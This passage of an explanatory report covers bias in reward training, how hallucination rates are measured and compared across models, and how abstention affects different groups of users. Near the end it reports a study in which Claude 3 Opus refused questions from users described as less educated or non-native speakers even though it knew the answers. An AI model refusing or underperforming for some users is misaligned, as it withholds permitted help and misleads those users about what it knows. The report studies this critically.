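The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises the difference. Another approach penalises the difference between two groups' average scores. This does not require matched pairs, but it does require knowing which group each answer concerns. Opposite errors can also cancel out, so a reward model that scores half of one group's answers too high and half too low could avoid the penalty.

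A neutral reward keeps training from adding bias but does not remove the bias already in the model. Suppose the starting model writes a nurse as a woman 90% of the time. If male and female nurses earn the same reward, the optimal policy still writes a woman 90% of the time. To reach an even split at β = 0.1, the reward for a male nurse would have to be about 0.22 (0.1 × ln 9) higher than for a female nurse.

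Kondapally and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning a language model directly rather than tuning its reward. They trained a small Llama model to give the dialect versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English versions. The gap between the scores for the two versions shrank for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately. When it saw both versions together, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight, including intelligence and articulateness.

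The paper's text and figure captions are inconsistent about which traits improved in separate ratings, so results for individual traits are unreliable. The overall pattern still suggests that equalising scores in one setting may not make a model fairer in another. Instructing the model to rate fairly sometimes worked better than the extra training, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

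Developers can use written principles to reward political balance without asking raters for their own views. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A model can apply such a rule to thousands of answers, but if it grades them one at a time, it can miss unequal treatment, just as a human rater can. Grading both answers to a matched pair of prompts together would let it penalise that treatment. Anthropic's published scores do not isolate the effect of the traits, because its models differ in many ways from the others tested.

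Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that companies usually write the principles without public participation. They cite a principle that favors the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience, as if a large and varied part of the world had one view. The one attempt they found with more public participation included only people in the United States.

### Which differences count as bias

People disagree about what a fair model would do, so better measurement cannot settle every case. If fairness means giving identical applicants identical scores, the small advantage for Black names in Törnberg's study is a bias. Someone who wants models to offset discrimination elsewhere might defend that advantage, since employers in earlier experiments called back fewer applicants with minority names. But that argument does not justify penalising the same applicants for their dialect.

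Bias is harder to identify in judgements of style. The models in Törnberg's study were 77 points less likely to call a text professional when it was in African American English. A defender could argue that the models were accurately describing what many employers expect. Törnberg argues that the dialect follows consistent rules and that the penalty has no linguistic basis. The defence is weaker still for judgements about the writer, because conventions about formal writing might explain a lower score for tone but can't justify rating the writer as less intelligent or convicting them more often.

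Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Treating two requests equally is a reasonable standard when people disagree about values. It works less well when one request rests on a false claim, because correcting only that claim may look like unequal treatment. Users' perceptions are a poor substitute for this standard in such cases. Supporters of a losing candidate may see an accurate account of the election as slanted, and a developer who trained a model to avoid that reaction could make it less truthful.

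## Do the gains hold in use, and who bears their cost?

The teams that proposed these training methods measured most of the gains themselves, usually on small models. Tests of released commercial models, which are a better guide to what users encounter, show that factual accuracy has improved but not which change in training improved it. They also rarely record which users get the remaining errors, or which get "I don't know" instead of an answer.

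### What a hallucination rate counts

AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis index, covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without tools such as web search, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions graded incorrect, partial or not attempted.

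The hallucination rate is measured only over the questions a model did not get right. The share of all questions it answered wrongly is therefore that rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) reports that its hallucination rate was 86%. The model therefore answered 0.86 × 43%, or about 37%, of all questions wrongly.

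The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table covers the original version of the test. The accuracy and hallucination rates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), and those for the two Claude models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The other columns are calculated from these rates.

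| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

GPT-5.5 had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. The rate only describes how a model responds when it lacks the right answer, so a user who wants to know how often it will give a wrong one also needs its accuracy.

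A model that knows very little can also have a low rate, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. According to Artificial Analysis, a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the newer version of the test, at 8%.

### The latest scores

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000. It dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had published, and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable. Models do about equally well on the new version's public and private questions, which suggests they haven't simply memorised the published ones.

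Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It gets about 12% of all questions wrong, and its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports the 4.2% as if it were a share of all questions. Voss also says the model gets at least 45% of questions right, so it can be wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

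Because of that caution, Gemini 4 Carbon gives a partial answer or none to somewhere between a third and just over half of the questions. It can't have got more than about 66% right, because its net score would then be among the top three, and it isn't. Fable 5.2 is the better model if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Gemini 4 Carbon becomes the better model once the harm reaches a threshold of 1.2 to 3.5 times the good, depending on its exact accuracy.

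### Companies' own figures

The figure 4.2% also appears in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, as the result of an internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that the figure changed to 2% within hours and returned to 4.2% by the next day. The figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and set-up of the model.

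Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out the margin of error. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin would be about 1.8 percentage points either way with 500 items and 0.6 with 5,000.

Independent testing of the same two models also found an improvement. Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by 4 points. Astra therefore gave at least two fifths fewer wrong answers than its predecessor. This is good evidence of a real improvement, even though OpenAI's 4.2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% measure different things.

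The evidence for GPT-6.1 Terra, a model OpenAI released in October 2026, is weaker. In *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, Blake (2026) reports that factual error rates fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's own benchmarks at low reasoning effort. Blake takes the lower figure to mean that the model fails in about one in six responses, but doesn't say whether OpenAI counted responses, claims or questions. The fall may be real, but the figures can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience.

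### Why a better release does not vindicate a method

Companies seldom disclose which change in training produced a gain. GPT-6 Astra might have improved because of a penalty on wrong answers, better pretraining data or longer reasoning, and Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cause. A fall in errors from one release to the next therefore doesn't show that any particular proposal works. To show that one does, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the change and publish both results.

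Hallucination rates don't fall with every release. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (The Decoder) reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 5 tended to answer more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose to 50%. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. The scores alone can't show whether Fable 5.1 knew slightly more or guessed slightly more.

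The arrowtsx.dev blogger blames size, arguing that very large models never learn to say "I don't know". The evidence is a handful of models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a rate of 94%, and the smaller GLM-5.2, with 28%. Those models also differ in their training, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement suggests that a developer can change the rate substantially between closely related releases.

### Conversations and web search

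AA-Omniscience consists of isolated questions, but people often ask a model to build on its earlier answers. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on medical guidelines, 250 on research and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and writes follow-up questions. The medical questions are limited to published guidelines, such as those from NICE, the British health body, so that a judge can check each claim against a source. In programming, the test checks for invented packages, faulty installation instructions and calls to functions that don't exist.

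Web search helps but leaves many errors. The best set-up in the study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still failed about 30% of the judge's checks. Models often cited a real source that didn't support the claim, a weakness the WebGPT and GopherCite papers had warned about. Opus 4.5 dates from late 2025, so newer models probably do better.

Search looks far more effective on easier questions. Without search, the share of false claims on FActScore's biographies ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven OpenAI models, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. When five of the seven could search, none of the five exceeded 5.7% on any of three tests, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Biographical facts are easy to find on a web page, but there may be no page that answers a lawyer's question about how one ruling affects another.

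Users also ask the same easy questions repeatedly. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often a model gets easy questions right on every attempt. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). Small error rates add up over repeated attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time gets ten independent attempts all right only about 90% of the time.

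### Whether users want to hear about doubt

Training a model to admit doubt helps users only if they act on that doubt, and developers may lose customers who dislike it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether the answers expressed certainty or were stated plainly. The researchers also found that raters in data used for preference training were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

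Hedging can still leave people better informed. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less, had less confidence in it and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

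The two studies show why a developer can't rely on user preference to decide how much doubt a model should express. The hedge that improved people's decisions also lowered their confidence in the product. A company that compares two versions of a model by asking users which they trust more could reject the one that helps them make better decisions.

Some users could get more cautious answers just by asking for them. Blake cites a study by First Page Sage, a marketing firm, in which an instruction to flag uncertainty reduced hallucinations by 26.9%. This is weak evidence, since Blake doesn't explain how the firm counted hallucinations. The instruction also helps only people who know to give it.

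### Who gets no answer

Models make more errors on facts that appear rarely in their training text. That text contains much more about a mayor in Ohio than about one in rural Malawi, and much more in English than in Yoruba. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore abstain more often for people who ask about the mayor in Malawi.

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on facts it has learned well and 20% accurate on the rest. It has learned 80 of the 100 facts that one group asks about, but only 40 of the 100 that another group asks about.

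| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, model always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| First group, model abstains when unsure | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Second group, model always answers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Second group, model abstains when unsure | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Abstention widens the gap in right answers between the two groups from 30 to 38, but it also spares the second group 48 wrong answers, compared with 16 for the first. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the second group gains three times as much from the change. Abstention still leaves most of that group's questions unanswered. It exposes the gap in the model's knowledge, but only better data or retrieval can close it.

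This example assumes that the model's confidence predicts its accuracy equally well for both groups. If it doesn't, abstention can make the model less accurate about one of them. Suppose the model confuses people in a smaller group with better-known namesakes, so that its confident answers about them are right 60% of the time and its less confident ones 70%. If it gives equal numbers of each, it is right 65% of the time when it answers everything, but only 60% when it answers only if confident. The developer may not notice this drop, because accuracy for the larger group rises and raises the average.

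In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied image and text classifiers that abstained when their confidence fell below a threshold. Abstaining raised average accuracy but often widened the gaps between groups, and it sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-off group. When the researchers trained the classifiers to be similarly accurate for every group before letting them abstain, abstaining helped all groups. Those classifiers were much simpler than today's assistants, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that uses one threshold for everyone.

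Abstention methods also work less well in languages with little training text. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, applied existing methods outside English and found performance gaps of up to 20.5% between these languages and those with plenty of training text. Having the model criticise its own answer in several related languages improved results by up to 9.2% in the languages with little training text. Developers therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold tuned in English will work in Swahili.

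The main leaderboards would not reveal such a gap. The Artificial Analysis index is primarily in English. The company's separate multilingual index covers 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, but it uses multiple-choice questions and counts only right answers. If a model guessed in one language and declined to answer in another, the index would show only a difference in accuracy. A test could reveal the gap by asking the same open-ended questions in each language and reporting the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions separately.

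### When the same question gets a different answer

Some models have treated the same question differently depending on who seemed to be asking, so uneven knowledge can't explain every difference. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short user descriptions that varied education, command of English and country of origin to questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model were all less accurate for users with less education or weaker English.

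Claude 3 Opus also declined to answer about 11% of questions from users described as less educated and not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt didn't describe the user. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so these refusals were not honest admissions of ignorance. A test that gives credit for every "I can't answer that" would count some of them as good behaviour.

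The result is weak evidence about current assistants because all three models are now old and the study stated the user's background outright, which people seldom do. But developers could easily repeat the test, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may pick up the user's background without being told.

### Who pays for mistakes

Most of the harm from errors currently falls on users and the people they work for. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over filings that cited 15 nonexistent cases. More lawyers now use models and more courts check citations, so the rise doesn't show that models have become more likely to invent them.

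Courts may make developers pay for some of the harm caused by their models' errors. Voss reports that in May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for harmful errors in its AI search summaries, treating the summaries as the company's own statements. If other courts agree, developers will pay more for wrong answers but still little for missing ones. Their cheapest response would be to make models abstain more often. People who ask about rarely recorded subjects or in poorly served languages would then lose the most answers.
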